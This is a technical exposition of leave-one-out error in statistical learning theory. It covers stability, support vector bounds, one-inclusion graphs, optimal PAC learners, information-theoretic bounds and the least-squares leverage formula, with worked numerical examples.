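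With 10 patterns and 10,000 coordinates, about ten coordinates will be off in every pattern. A vector of length 1 along one of these has zero training error but a risk of 1/2, and an empirical risk minimiser may choose it. With infinitely many coordinates, no amount of data prevents this. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training error makes the algorithm return the zero vector instead. For any convex loss that changes no faster than w does, the same penalty gives a stability of order 1/(λn), regardless of the number of coordinates.

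Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, in this general setting, a problem can be learned if and only if there is a stable algorithm whose training error approaches the lowest possible. They also conjectured that high-probability bounds hold for the penalised algorithm, which Feldman and Vondrák confirmed in 2019. With λ = (log n)/√n, the penalised algorithm's risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most order log(n/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ, in any number of dimensions. For several standard convex problems in d dimensions, the best bound from uniform convergence is larger than the stability bound by a factor of at least order √d.

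## How can the leave-one-out error be bounded without computing it?

For some algorithms, we can tell in advance that only a few deletions could cause a mistake. Suppose that on every sample of n + 1 points, at most m of the n + 1 deletions do so. The leave-one-out error on n + 1 points is then at most m/(n + 1). Since its average is the expected risk at size n,

Rₙ ≤ m/(n + 1)

This counting argument requires independent data and 0-1 loss, but it does not require refitting or a proof of stability. The difficulty is finding a small m, which is easiest in the realisable case.

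### A cut on a line

Suppose a machine works at every temperature up to an unknown limit and fails above it. After n tests, the learner sets its cutoff at the highest temperature at which the machine worked. Deleting a test moves the cutoff only if that test was the success at the highest temperature. The cutoff then drops to the next highest success, and the learner wrongly predicts a failure at the deleted temperature. At most one deletion causes a mistake, and the expected risk is at most 1/(n + 1), or 1% with 99 tests.

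The bound is nearly tight here. If temperatures vary continuously and a share q of them lie below the limit, the exact expected risk is (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1). The bound exceeds this value only because all n + 1 tests might be failures, in which case no deletion causes a mistake.

The count also works for rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, if the learner draws the smallest rectangle around the positive points. Deleting a point can cause a mistake only if it is the only positive point on one of the rectangle's four sides. At most four points meet this condition, so the expected risk is at most 4/(n + 1).

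### Support vector machines

A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. With labels −1 and 1, it predicts the sign of a score

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b

where k is a kernel, b is a constant and no weight αᵢ is negative. The support vectors are the training points with positive weight. If the data are separable, meaning that some boundary classifies every training point correctly, the support vectors lie on the edges of the gap and have yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1. The other points do not affect the boundary.

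Deleting a point that is not a support vector does not change the trained machine, which still classifies that point correctly. So the number of leave-one-out mistakes is at most the number of support vectors. If samples of 1,000 points give 40 support vectors on average, the expected risk of a machine trained on 999 points is at most 4%. If a single sample of 1,000 points gives 40 support vectors, its leave-one-out error is at most 4%, but the risk may be higher.

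When the classes overlap, the usual version of the support vector machine allows some training errors. The number of support vectors still bounds the number of leave-one-out errors, but every misclassified training point is a support vector, so the bound can never fall below the number of training errors.

Many support vectors are still classified correctly after we delete them. For the five points on a line in the opening example, the boundary is at 1.75 and the support vectors are the points at 1 and 2.5. Deleting the point at 1 moves the boundary to 1.25, which leaves that point on the correct side. The bound is 2/5, while the leave-one-out error is 1/5.

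A second bound uses the margin M, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Evgeniou, Pontil and Elisseeff (2004), in *Leave One Out Error, Stability, and Generalization of Voting Combinations of Classifiers*, give the argument for separable data and machines without the constant b:

1. Deleting point i lowers yᵢf(xᵢ) by at most αᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ).
2. For a support vector, yᵢf(xᵢ) starts at 1, so a mistake requires αᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) ≥ 1.
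3. Let r² be the largest value of k(xᵢ, xᵢ) among the support vectors. The weights add up to 1/M², so at most r²/M² deletions can cause a mistake.

With a Gaussian kernel, r = 1, so a margin of 0.2 means at most 25 mistakes, or 2.5% of 1,000 points, regardless of the number of input variables.

The margin bound treats every support vector as if it were as far as possible from the others. In *Bounds on Error Expectation for Support Vector Machines*, Vapnik and Chapelle (2000) replaced this worst case with the span of a support vector. The span Sᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the nearest weighted combination of the other support vectors, with weights that add up to 1 and stay within certain limits. If deleting xᵢ leaves the other support vectors the same, yᵢf(xᵢ) falls by exactly αᵢSᵢ². The span rule counts the points for which this fall is at least the original yᵢf(xᵢ).

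For example, take class A points at (−4, 0) and (−1, 0), and class B points at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The boundary is the vertical axis, and all the points except (−4, 0) are support vectors.

| Deleted point | αᵢ | Sᵢ² | yᵢf(xᵢ) predicted by the span | Actual yᵢf(xᵢ) after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | −1 | −0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

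A negative value counts as a leave-one-out mistake. The support-vector count allows up to three mistakes in four, while the span rule correctly predicts one mistake. The rule's first value is inaccurate because deleting (−1, 0) turns (−4, 0) into a support vector. The rule is therefore an approximation, not a guaranteed bound.

Chapelle and Vapnik tested the rule in the late 1990s in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*. They trained machines on 23 sets of 317 handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and on 100 random sets of 200 breast-cancer cases. The predicted error was almost identical to the test error across the kernel widths they tried in the first task and the penalties for training mistakes they tried in the second. Computing the spans took about as long as training. An older bound based on the margin also found the best kernel width for the digits, but its values ran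 into the thousands even though each training set had only 317 points.

### The one-inclusion graph

The cut and the rectangle are specific to their classes. In *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) found an algorithm with a similar guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d, in the realisable case. It uses n labelled points to predict the label of one test input, as follows.

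1. List every labelling of the n + 1 inputs that some classifier in the class produces. These labellings are the vertices of a graph.
2. Join two labellings with an edge if they differ at exactly one input.
3. Give each edge a direction, without looking at the known labels.
4. Find the labellings that agree with the n known labels. If there is only one, predict its label for the test input. If there are two, an edge joins them, and the prediction comes from the labelling to which the edge points.

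The leave-one-out procedure hides each of the n + 1 labels in turn. The algorithm is wrong about a hidden label exactly when the edge for that input points away from the true labelling, so the number of leave-one-out mistakes equals the number of such edges. If at most d edges point away from every labelling, the expected risk is at most d/(n + 1).

For three temperatures in the machine example, the graph is a single path:

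+++ → ++− → +−− → −−−

At most one arrow leaves each labelling, and these arrows reproduce the learner that cuts at the highest success.

Suppose a drug works only within some range of doses, and of the low, medium and high doses we have tested two. Ranges have VC dimension 2 and allow every labelling of the three doses except +−+. We point each edge towards the labelling with fewer pluses.

| Labelling | Arrows lead to | Leave-one-out mistakes if it is true |
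|---|---|---|
| +++ | −++ and ++− | 2 |
| ++− | −+− and +−− | 2 |
| −++ | −−+ and −+− | 2 |
| +−−, −+− or −−+ | −−− | 1 |
| −−− | none | 0 |

Suppose the truth is ++−. If we hide the low dose, the labellings ++− and −+− both fit, and the arrow leads to −+−, so the algorithm wrongly predicts that the low dose fails. It also makes a mistake when we hide the medium dose. If we hide the high dose, the arrow leads from +++ to ++−, and the prediction is right. The leave-one-out error is therefore 2/3, which equals d/(n + 1).

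The graph has nine edges but only seven labellings, so in any orientation at least one labelling has two or more edges leaving it. A randomised version avoids this by splitting each edge's direction between its two ends, which lowers the bound in this example from 2/3 to 3/7. Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein (2008) proved in *Shifting* that randomising always brings the bound below d/(n + 1).

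For a general class, a version of Hall's theorem from graph theory guarantees a suitable orientation if every set of N labellings has at most dN edges within it. We can prove this by simplifying the set without losing edges:

1. Choose an input. In each labelling that has a plus there, change the plus to a minus, unless the result is already in the set. This keeps the number of labellings, loses no edges and does not raise the VC dimension.
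2. Repeat for all the inputs until nothing changes. From any labelling, we can now turn any selection of pluses into minuses and stay in the set. A labelling with more than d pluses would therefore give more than d inputs that the set labels in every possible way, which is impossible.
3. Each edge now joins a labelling to one with one fewer plus. Counting each edge at the end with more pluses gives at most d edges per labelling.

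*The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* (Li, Long and Srinivasan, 2001) showed that no algorithm's worst-case guarantee can improve on d/(n + 1) by more than a factor that tends to 1. The usual bound for classifiers with zero training error is larger by a factor of order log(n/d). But the one-inclusion graph algorithm is hardly practical, because each new test input needs a new graph, which can have more than 10²³ labellings when d = 10 and there are 1,001 inputs.

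### Averages that hide disasters

The bound d/(n + 1) limits an average over samples. Markov's inequality turns it into a high-probability guarantee, because a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ:

R(A(S)) ≤ d/((n + 1)δ), with probability at least 1 − δ

With d = 10, 1,000 points and δ = 0.01, this bound is useless, since it only limits the risk to 99.9%. Some algorithms do far better than Markov's inequality guarantees. The temperature learner's risk exceeds ε only if no test falls in a stretch of probability ε just below the limit, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 tests, its risk exceeds 0.7% on fewer than one sample in 1,000.

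Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 question was about this gap between averages and single samples. In *The Optimal PAC Algorithm* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), Warmuth (2004) asked for a learner whose risk is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, the best possible order. He conjectured that the one-inclusion graph algorithm was such a learner.

Aden-Ali and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2022. Their simplest example uses the class of classifiers that label at most one input plus, which has d = 1, and a true classifier that labels every input minus. For any n + 1 inputs, one edge may point away from the all-minus labelling, so the algorithm can be wrong about one of the inputs when its label is hidden. The orientation determines which one, and Aden-Ali and colleagues choose it so that these mistakes fall on the same few training sets.

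With four equally likely inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and two distinct training points, we can choose the mistakes like this:

| Three inputs | Mistake when we hide | Training pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 1 and 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2 and 3 |

After training on 1 and 4, or on 2 and 3, the algorithm is wrong about both unseen inputs, so its risk is 1/2. After training on any of the other four pairs, its risk is zero.

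For larger samples, the construction takes 2n inputs and makes a training set bad if the sum of its inputs leaves a chosen remainder when divided by 2n + 1. In the small example, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both leave remainder 0. No n + 1 inputs contain two bad training sets, because the two sets would differ in only one input and so leave different remainders. The algorithm therefore never makes more than the one mistake it is permitted. For the best choice of remainder, the proportion of training sets that are bad is at least 1/(2n + 1).

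With 1,000 distinct training points, the risk is then 50% on at least one in every 2,001 training sets. On those sets, the leave-one-out error is at most 0.1%. As in Kearns and Ron's example with sums of inputs, deleting one point can completely change the predictions.

Aden-Ali and colleagues extend the construction to most classes of practical interest, including ranges on a line and half-planes. For each δ in a wide range, some orientation that meets the d/(n + 1) bound up to a constant has, with probability δ, a risk of at least order d/(nδ), which is as bad as Markov's inequality allows. (The theorem as printed has probability 1 − δ, which must be a slip, because it would contradict the bound on the average.) The counting argument alone therefore cannot give a high-probability guarantee, although other orientations of the same graph can be optimal.

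### Voting over several predictors

One repair, which Haussler and colleagues had already used, is to divide the sample into about log(1/δ) parts, train a classifier on each and pick the best. The classifiers are unlikely to all be bad, but each is trained on only a fraction of the data, so the risk bound is of order d log(1/δ)/n, where the logarithm multiplies d instead of being added to it.

Steve Hanneke achieved the best order with a majority vote over many classifiers that each minimise the training error, building on an almost optimal method from Simon (2015). Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then showed in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) that voting also achieves this order with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which falls short of it alone. They train the algorithm on the first n/4 points, then on the first n/4 + 1, and so on up to n − 1, and take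 a majority vote. The proof combines two analyses of the same sequence of tests.

1. Test each predictor on the next point in the sample. A predictor trained on t points errs with probability at most d/(t + 1), so the expected number of mistakes is at most about d log 4, or 1.4d. Starting from the first point would give order d log n.
2. Now run the sequence backwards, removing the points in random order. Each removal is a leave-one-out test on a random remaining point. Whatever happened earlier, it causes a mistake with probability at most d divided by the number of points remaining. The total is therefore rarely much larger than its average.
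3. Running forwards again, each predictor meets a fresh point, so the number of mistakes is close to the sum of the predictors' risks. Their average risk is therefore small with high probability.
4. Where the majority is wrong, at least half the predictors are wrong, so the vote has at most twice their average risk.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the vote is at most

9.64(d + log(2/δ))/n

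The argument works for any symmetric algorithm with a small leave-one-out error on every realisable sample. Simpler votes can also be optimal in the binary case. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) cites proofs for bagging and for a vote among three classifiers with zero training error, the latter from June 2026.

### Stable compression schemes

Some algorithms need no vote. A compression scheme of size k selects at most k training points and can rebuild from them a predictor that labels the whole sample correctly. The scheme is stable if deleting any of the other points leaves the selection, and hence the predictor, unchanged. The temperature learner has a stable scheme of size 1, and the rectangle learner has one of size 4. For separable data with p input variables, a support vector machine without a kernel has a stable scheme of size p + 1.

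The counting argument gives an expected risk of at most k/(n + 1). Stability also gives a strong high-probability bound:

1. Cut the sample into 2k equal blocks. The selected points occupy at most k of them, so some k blocks contain every selected point.
2. By stability, training on those k blocks alone gives the same predictor. It makes no mistakes on the other n/2 points, which are fresh tests for it.
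3. For any fixed choice of k blocks, a predictor with risk above ε passes all n/2 tests with probability at most exp(−εn/2).
4. There are at most 4ᵏ ways to choose the blocks. Adding up their probabilities and setting the total equal to δ gives a risk of at most (2/n)(k log 4 + log(1/δ)).

In 2020, Olivier Bousquet, Steve Hanneke, Shay Moran and Nikita Zhivotovskiy used stable compression to prove an optimal bound for support vector machines. The table compares the guarantees for d = k = 10 and δ = 0.01.

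| Guarantee | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| One-inclusion graph with Markov's inequality | 99.9% | 10.0% |
| Vote over one-inclusion predictors | 14.7% | 1.5% |
| Stable compression scheme | 3.7% | 0.4% |

The bad one-inclusion algorithm lacks this stability. In the four-input example, it makes mistakes on both unseen inputs when trained on inputs 1 and 4, and no smaller selection of training points would reliably reproduce that behaviour.

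### More than two classes

With three or more classes, hiding a label can leave more than two labellings that fit, and an edge joins them all. The leave-one-out error then depends on the density of the graph, which measures how many edges a set of labellings can have relative to its size. Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz conjectured in 2014 that the density is at most a constant times what is now called the DS dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a finite set of labellings such that, for each labelling and each input, the set has another labelling that differs only at that input. With two classes, the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

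Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proved the conjecture, with a constant of 1. Together with the vote over prefixes, this shows that

9.64(D + log(2/δ))/ε

points are enough for a risk of at most ε, where D is the DS dimension. Earlier bounds grew like D^1.5. The number of classes does not appear and can even be infinite. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same route from density to a vote for models that generate their answers step by step.

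The graph's density also bounds the excess leave-one-out loss when the learner predicts probabilities. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) proves that if the average degree in every part of the graph is at most μ, the excess logarithmic loss on N points is at most about μ log(N)/N.

### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case, the class may contain no classifier with zero risk. The true labelling may then be missing from the one-inclusion graph, so Philip Long proposed in the late 1990s that the edges between all possible labellings be oriented instead. But Long's bound multiplies the error of the best labelling in the class by 15. If the best classifier is wrong on 10% of the sample, the bound is at least 150%.

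Mathiasen and colleagues reduced the 15 to 1. Their orientation comes from a kind of hold-out test. For each labelling and each input, imagine choosing a random half of the inputs that leaves this one out, and finding the classifier with the fewest errors on that half. Two labellings that differ only at the left-out input lead to the same classifier, which is right for one of them and wrong for the other. The probability of being wrong therefore splits each edge between its two ends, and Hall's theorem turns these fractions into definite directions. If L is the lowest training error in the class, the leave-one-out error on every sample is at most

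L + 120√(dL/n) + 7202d/n

To get a high-probability bound, they again combine predictors trained on successive prefixes. A majority vote could double the risk, which is harmless when the best risk is zero but not when it is 10%. They therefore average the predictions and use a separate third of the sample to choose the cut-off between the two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk exceeds the lowest risk in the class, R(h*), by at most

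C(√(R(h*)(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n)

No learner can improve on this order for any value of R(h*). But the constant C is 700 million, so with d = 10, δ = 0.01 and R(h*) = 0.1, the bound guarantees a risk below 0.2 only with about 7 × 10¹⁹ points or more.

The team developed the key lemma with help from OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol found an essentially correct proof outline in 11 of 16 runs when given the statement of the lemma without a hint for its proof, and more detailed hints for the other steps.

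The agnostic problem with many classes depends on two dimensions. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) introduced the second one into the bound. This is the Natarajan dimension N, the largest number of inputs at which the class can choose freely between two labels per input. Combined with Pabbaraju's result, it gives a sample size of order

D/ε + (N + log(1/δ))/ε²

up to logarithmic factors, for a risk within ε of the best in the class. If D = 100, N = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 10,000 and the N/ε² part of the second is 100,000, so the smaller dimension matters more. *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transductive Learning* (2026) constructs a leave-one-out learner in which the two dimensions play these separate roles.

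Other recent work changes what the learner must guarantee. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) adapts the graph to control the error within each of several groups of inputs, and extends this to the agnostic case. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) covers classifiers that are undefined on some inputs, such as those too close to a boundary. It obtains its leave-one-out bound by adapting a method for predicting a sequence of labels one at a time, without using a one-inclusion graph. It then combines the predictions as Mathiasen and colleagues did.

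## What does information theory add to leave-one-out bounds?

Information theory shows that a classifier with zero training error has low expected risk if its losses reveal little about which point we left out. This result matches the counting argument's best guarantees up to a constant factor but does not improve on them. For other algorithms, the bounds are weaker and sometimes do not shrink as the sample grows.

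### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x))

With natural logarithms, a fair coin flip has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. A random choice among 1,000 points has an entropy of log 1000, or 6.9. A yes-or-no outcome with a 2% chance of "yes" has an entropy of only 0.098, because we can usually predict it.

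The mutual information I(X; U) is the average fall in the entropy of U when we learn X. If U is a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 and X is whether U is odd or even, learning X leaves 500 possibilities, so the mutual information is log 1000 − log 500 = log 2. Conditional mutual information, I(X; U | Z), is the same quantity when we already know Z.

In the mid-2010s, Russo and Zou, and then Xu and Raginsky, used the mutual information between the training sample and the trained predictor to bound the expected gap between risk and training error. But this information can be infinite even when learning is easy. For example, the temperature learner's cutoff matches one training input to infinitely many decimal places, yet the learner's expected risk is at most 1/(n + 1).

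Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solved this by measuring only the information about which points the algorithm trained on. They draw 2n points in n pairs and flip a coin for each pair to choose the training point. The other n points are used only in the proof. An observer who knows all 2n points tries to infer the coin flips from the predictor, or only from its losses. There are n flips, so the information about them is at most n log 2.

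### Hiding one point

Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, replaced the n pairs with a single hidden point:

1. Draw n + 1 independent points, Z = (z₁, …, zₙ₊₁).
2. Pick a position U at random and hide the point there.
3. Train the algorithm on the other n points.
4. List the predictor's losses on all n + 1 points, including the hidden one. Call this list L.
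5. Give an observer both Z and L, and ask how much L reveals about U.

The leave-one-out conditional mutual information is I(L; U | Z). The table compares it with the 2n-point version, and I stands for the information in each case. The last two rows assume losses between 0 and 1.

| | 2n-point version | Leave-one-out version |
|---|---|---|
| Possible training sets | 2ⁿ | n + 1 |
| Largest possible information | n log 2 | log(n + 1) |
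| Bound on the expected risk, with zero training error | I/(n log 2) | I/log(n + 1) |
| Bound on the expected gap between risk and training error | √(2I/n) | √(2I) |

The observer sees the losses and not the predictor because a predictor can reveal far more than its mistakes do. Suppose there is a gap between the temperatures at which the machine works and those at which it fails. A learner can put its cutoff anywhere in the gap, so it could encode the whole training set in the cutoff's digits. The predictor would then reveal U completely, and a bound based on the predictor would equal 1, although the expected risk is still of order 1/n.

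### Why the information bounds the risk

For interpolating algorithms with losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

Rₙ ≤ I(L; U | Z)/log(n + 1)

Under 0-1 loss it has a short proof:

1. An interpolating classifier makes no mistakes on its training points. L therefore has a single 1, at the hidden point, or consists entirely of zeros.
2. Suppose first that the observer sees L but not Z. With probability Rₙ the list contains a 1, which identifies the hidden point and removes all the uncertainty, log(n + 1).
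3. If L is all zeros, the observer learns nothing. The points are independent and identically distributed, so a mistake was equally likely at every position.
4. Therefore I(L; U) = Rₙ log(n + 1).
5. Z is independent of U, so showing Z to the observer as well cannot reduce the information. Hence Rₙ log(n + 1) ≤ I(L; U | Z).

Once the observer knows Z, an all-zero list can be informative too. Suppose the temperature learner has five tests, three of them successes. It makes a mistake only if we hide the highest success, so an all-zero list rules out that point and leaves four candidates. The information is log 5 − 0.8 log 4, or 0.50, compared with 0.2 log 5, or 0.32, if only the mistake were informative. Haghifam and colleagues use a similar example to warn against an incorrect proof that ignores this information.

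Step 4 shows that I(L; U) is just the risk in different units, so it is no easier to calculate than the risk. Haghifam and colleagues accept this, but argue that a looser measure explains more if it still shows that the risk is small, because it does not merely restate the risk.

### From the leave-one-out error to the information

Let r be the leave-one-out error on the n + 1 points in Z. For an interpolating classifier, this is the probability that L contains a 1 once Z is fixed. The information cannot exceed the entropy of L, which comes from whether there is a 1 and, if so, where. Whether there is a 1 has the entropy of a biased coin flip, known as the binary entropy:

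h(r) = r log(1/r) + (1 − r) log(1/(1 − r))

The position of the 1 adds at most log(n + 1), but only in a fraction r of cases. So

I(L; U | Z) ≤ E[h(r) + r log(n + 1)]

For example, if n + 1 = 1000 and the leave-one-out error is 0.02 on every sample, the information is at most 0.098 + 0.138 = 0.236. Dividing by log 1000 gives a bound of 0.034 on the expected risk.

The leave-one-out error on n + 1 points is an unbiased estimate of Rₙ, so the expected risk in this example is exactly 0.02. The information-theoretic bound is 70% higher than this, and it limits only the average risk over samples.

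Haghifam and colleagues state that their upper and lower bounds agree within a factor of two for large samples. The lower bound on the information is Rₙ log(n + 1), and the upper bound adds h(Rₙ), which is about Rₙ log(1/Rₙ) when the risk is small. The upper bound is about twice the lower one if the risk falls like 1/n, because log(1/Rₙ) is then close to log n. The factor is 1.5 if the risk falls like 1/√n, and 1 if the risk levels off above zero. It can exceed two if the risk falls faster than 1/n.

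We can remove most of this gap by counting the possible positions of the mistake more carefully. In the example, a deterministic algorithm errs at only 20 of the 1,000 positions, so the entropy of the position is log 20 and not log 1000. The information is then 0.098 + 0.02 log 20 = 0.158, and the bound on the risk falls from 0.034 to 0.023. In general, for a given Z, the information is at most

r log(n + 1) + (1 − r) log(1/(1 − r))

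The second term is at most r, so the resulting bound is at most 1 + 1/log(n + 1) times the expected risk, or about 1.14 times with 1,000 points. This also holds for randomised algorithms, because an all-zero list multiplies the probability that a given point is the hidden one by at most 1/(1 − r).

### The optimal rate for VC classes

Steinke and Zakynthinou showed that every class of VC dimension d has an empirical risk minimiser whose information in the 2n-point version is at most d log n + 2. This holds because the class can label 2n points in only about nᵈ ways. In the realisable case, the result bounds the expected risk by order d log(n)/n, which is too large by a factor of log n. They conjectured that some algorithm would reveal information proportional to d, whatever the sample size.

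*On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes in the Realizable Case* (2020) proved that this is impossible if the algorithm must return a member of the class. In *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021), Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues used a stable compression scheme to remove the logarithm for support vector machines without a kernel. With p input variables, the expected risk is at most 2(p + 1)/n. But their general method still left a factor of log n for the one-inclusion graph algorithm.

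The leave-one-out version removes it. The algorithm's leave-one-out error is at most d/(n + 1), so the entropy bound limits its expected risk to about 2d/(n + 1) for large n. This was the first information-theoretic bound of the optimal order for all VC classes. The table compares the guarantees for d = 10 and n = 999.

| Argument | Bound on the expected risk |
|---|---|
| Counting leave-one-out mistakes directly | 1.0% |
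| Leave-one-out information, as published | 2.1% |
| 2n-point information, for an empirical risk minimiser | 10.3% |

The proof relies on the count by Haussler and colleagues, so it gives neither a new algorithm nor a better guarantee. It does show that measuring information need not introduce a factor of log n into the bound.

Until October 2026, leave-one-out information was the only kind known to achieve this. Hanneke and Wang then proved, in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, that the losses in the 2n-point version can also reveal information of only order d. Their algorithm trains five classifiers on separate fifths of the shuffled data, with some points duplicated, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least three classifiers are wrong, which makes mistakes rarer and lowers the entropy of the losses. The result also covers more than two classes,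 with the DS dimension in place of d.

The vote may make some training errors, which the sharp leave-one-out bound does not allow. Hanneke and Wang suggest that this restriction may be why leave-one-out information has found few applications. However, the constants in their bound are so large that, with the one-inclusion graph algorithm as the base classifier, it falls below 1 only with tens of thousands of points per unit of VC dimension.

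### When the bound does not shrink

For algorithms that make training errors, the available bound is

Rₙ − E[TR(S)] ≤ √(2 I(L; U | Z))

This is much weaker. In the earlier example, where the information is 0.158, it gives 0.56 instead of 0.023. Rammal, Achille and colleagues (2022) concurrently developed the same idea in *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* and proved a bound about half as large, roughly √(I/2). They measured the information in the predictor's weights or predictions, but their proof also works when it is measured in the losses.

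In the 2n-point version, we divide the information by n before taking the square root, but in the leave-one-out version we don't divide by n, because it tests only one point at a time. *Towards the Generalization of Multi-view Learning* (2025), which studies learning from several descriptions of the same object, finds the same difference between its two kinds of bound.

*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this can be with the sample mean. Suppose the data are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and we use squared loss. The expected gap between risk and training error is 1/(2n), or 0.0005 with 1,000 flips. But an observer who knows all n + 1 flips can work out from the mean of the other n whether the hidden flip was a 0 or a 1. This rules out about half the positions, so the information stays close to log 2 however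 large n is. Even the smaller bound, √(I/2), stays near 0.59.

Here the mean reveals the hidden value, but deleting that value barely changes the mean or its losses. The bound depends on the amount of information revealed, regardless of how little it affects the risk.

Lu and colleagues fix this by showing the observer only one of the n + 1 points at a time. An observer who sees one flip and the mean can hardly tell whether that flip was used in training, so the new bound shrinks as n grows. They also let the number of hidden points vary. The resulting family includes the leave-one-out bound as a special case and approaches the older bounds of Russo, Zou, Xu and Raginsky as the number of hidden points goes to infinity. Others have concentrated on the 2n-point version. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (Wang and Mao, 2023) proves several sharper bounds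 for that version.

### Estimating the information for neural networks

To use any of these bounds on a real algorithm, we have to bound or estimate the information. Deleting a point usually changes a deterministic algorithm's weights slightly, so the exact weights identify the deleted point and the information takes its maximum value. Rammal and colleagues, who tried this with neural networks, therefore add random noise to the weights or predictions to hide small changes.

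Let N be the number of points, hᵢ the predictions on all N points after deleting point i, and σ the standard deviation of normally distributed noise. The information in the noisy predictions is at most

log N − (1/N) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/(2σ²))

The limit is close to zero when the deletions barely change the predictions compared with the noise, because every exponential is then close to 1. It reaches log N when every deletion leads to very different predictions, because only the terms with i = j then matter. The formula therefore links the information directly to stability. It needs N retrainings, compared with up to 2ⁿ for the 2n-point version.

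Rammal and colleagues applied it to ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, after further training on two smaller image sets. The network made no training errors on either set.

| Data | Test error | Bound from predictions | Bound from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 0.339 | 0.493 | 9.65 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.134 | 0.514 | 8.51 |

The bounds from the predictions are informative, since they are well below 1, but they rank the two data sets in the wrong order. They are also estimates, because the team deleted only ten images from each set, one at a time, with three random seeds. They apply to the noisy predictions, and more noise lowers the bounds but makes the noisy network less accurate.

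The weight-based figures are useless as bounds and cannot come from the formula as printed. The information is at most log N, so that formula could give a bound of 9.65 only with more than 10⁸⁰ images. The figures presumably come from a looser formula.

*In Good GRACEs* (2025) connects leave-one-out information to a score for choosing which large model a smaller one should learn from. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) applies the broader framework to false statements by language models. By replacing the losses with scores for factual accuracy, it turns a bound on generalisation into a limit on how well those scores can separate true statements from false ones.

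## Can it be computed without refitting the model n times?

For least squares and ridge regression, a single fit is enough to compute the leave-one-out error exactly. For many other penalised models, such as logistic regression, a single fit and one matrix inversion give a close approximation. The approximations available for large neural networks are either unreliable or require a lot of computation.

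### The leverage formula

In least squares, every fitted value is a weighted sum of the labels:

ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Here X is the table of inputs, with one row per point and one column per coefficient. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the leverage of point i, which is how much the fitted value at point i rises when we raise that point's label by 1. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to p, the number of coefficients. Points with unusual inputs have high leverage.

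Let eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ be the ordinary residual, and let dᵢ be the deleted residual, which is yᵢ minus the prediction for point i from the model fitted without that point. We can find dᵢ as follows.

1. The fit without point i predicts yᵢ − dᵢ at xᵢ.
2. Put the point back, but with this prediction as its label. The fit stays the same, because it was already the best for the other points and has no error on the new one.
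3. This fit and the original one now use the same n inputs, and their labels differ only at point i, by dᵢ. Their fitted values there differ by Hᵢᵢdᵢ, so ŷᵢ − (yᵢ − dᵢ) = Hᵢᵢdᵢ.
4. The left side equals dᵢ − eᵢ. Therefore

dᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − Hᵢᵢ)

The sum of the squared deleted residuals is Allen's PRESS, so under squared loss the leave-one-out error is PRESS/n. For the sample mean, every leverage is 1/n, which gives the factor n/(n − 1) found earlier.

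The table fits a straight line to five points.

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Deleted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.28 | −1.28 | 0.28 | −1.78 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.64 | 1.36 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.16 | −0.16 | 0.92 | −2.00 |

The training error is 0.70, PRESS is 10.22 and the leave-one-out error is 2.04. The point at x = 10 has a small residual only because it pulls the line towards itself. Without it, the line would predict 7 there, not 5.

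If a point has leverage 1, the formula gives 0/0. This happens when a coefficient depends on that point alone, for example when a category has only one member. Deleting the point then leaves the coefficient undetermined.

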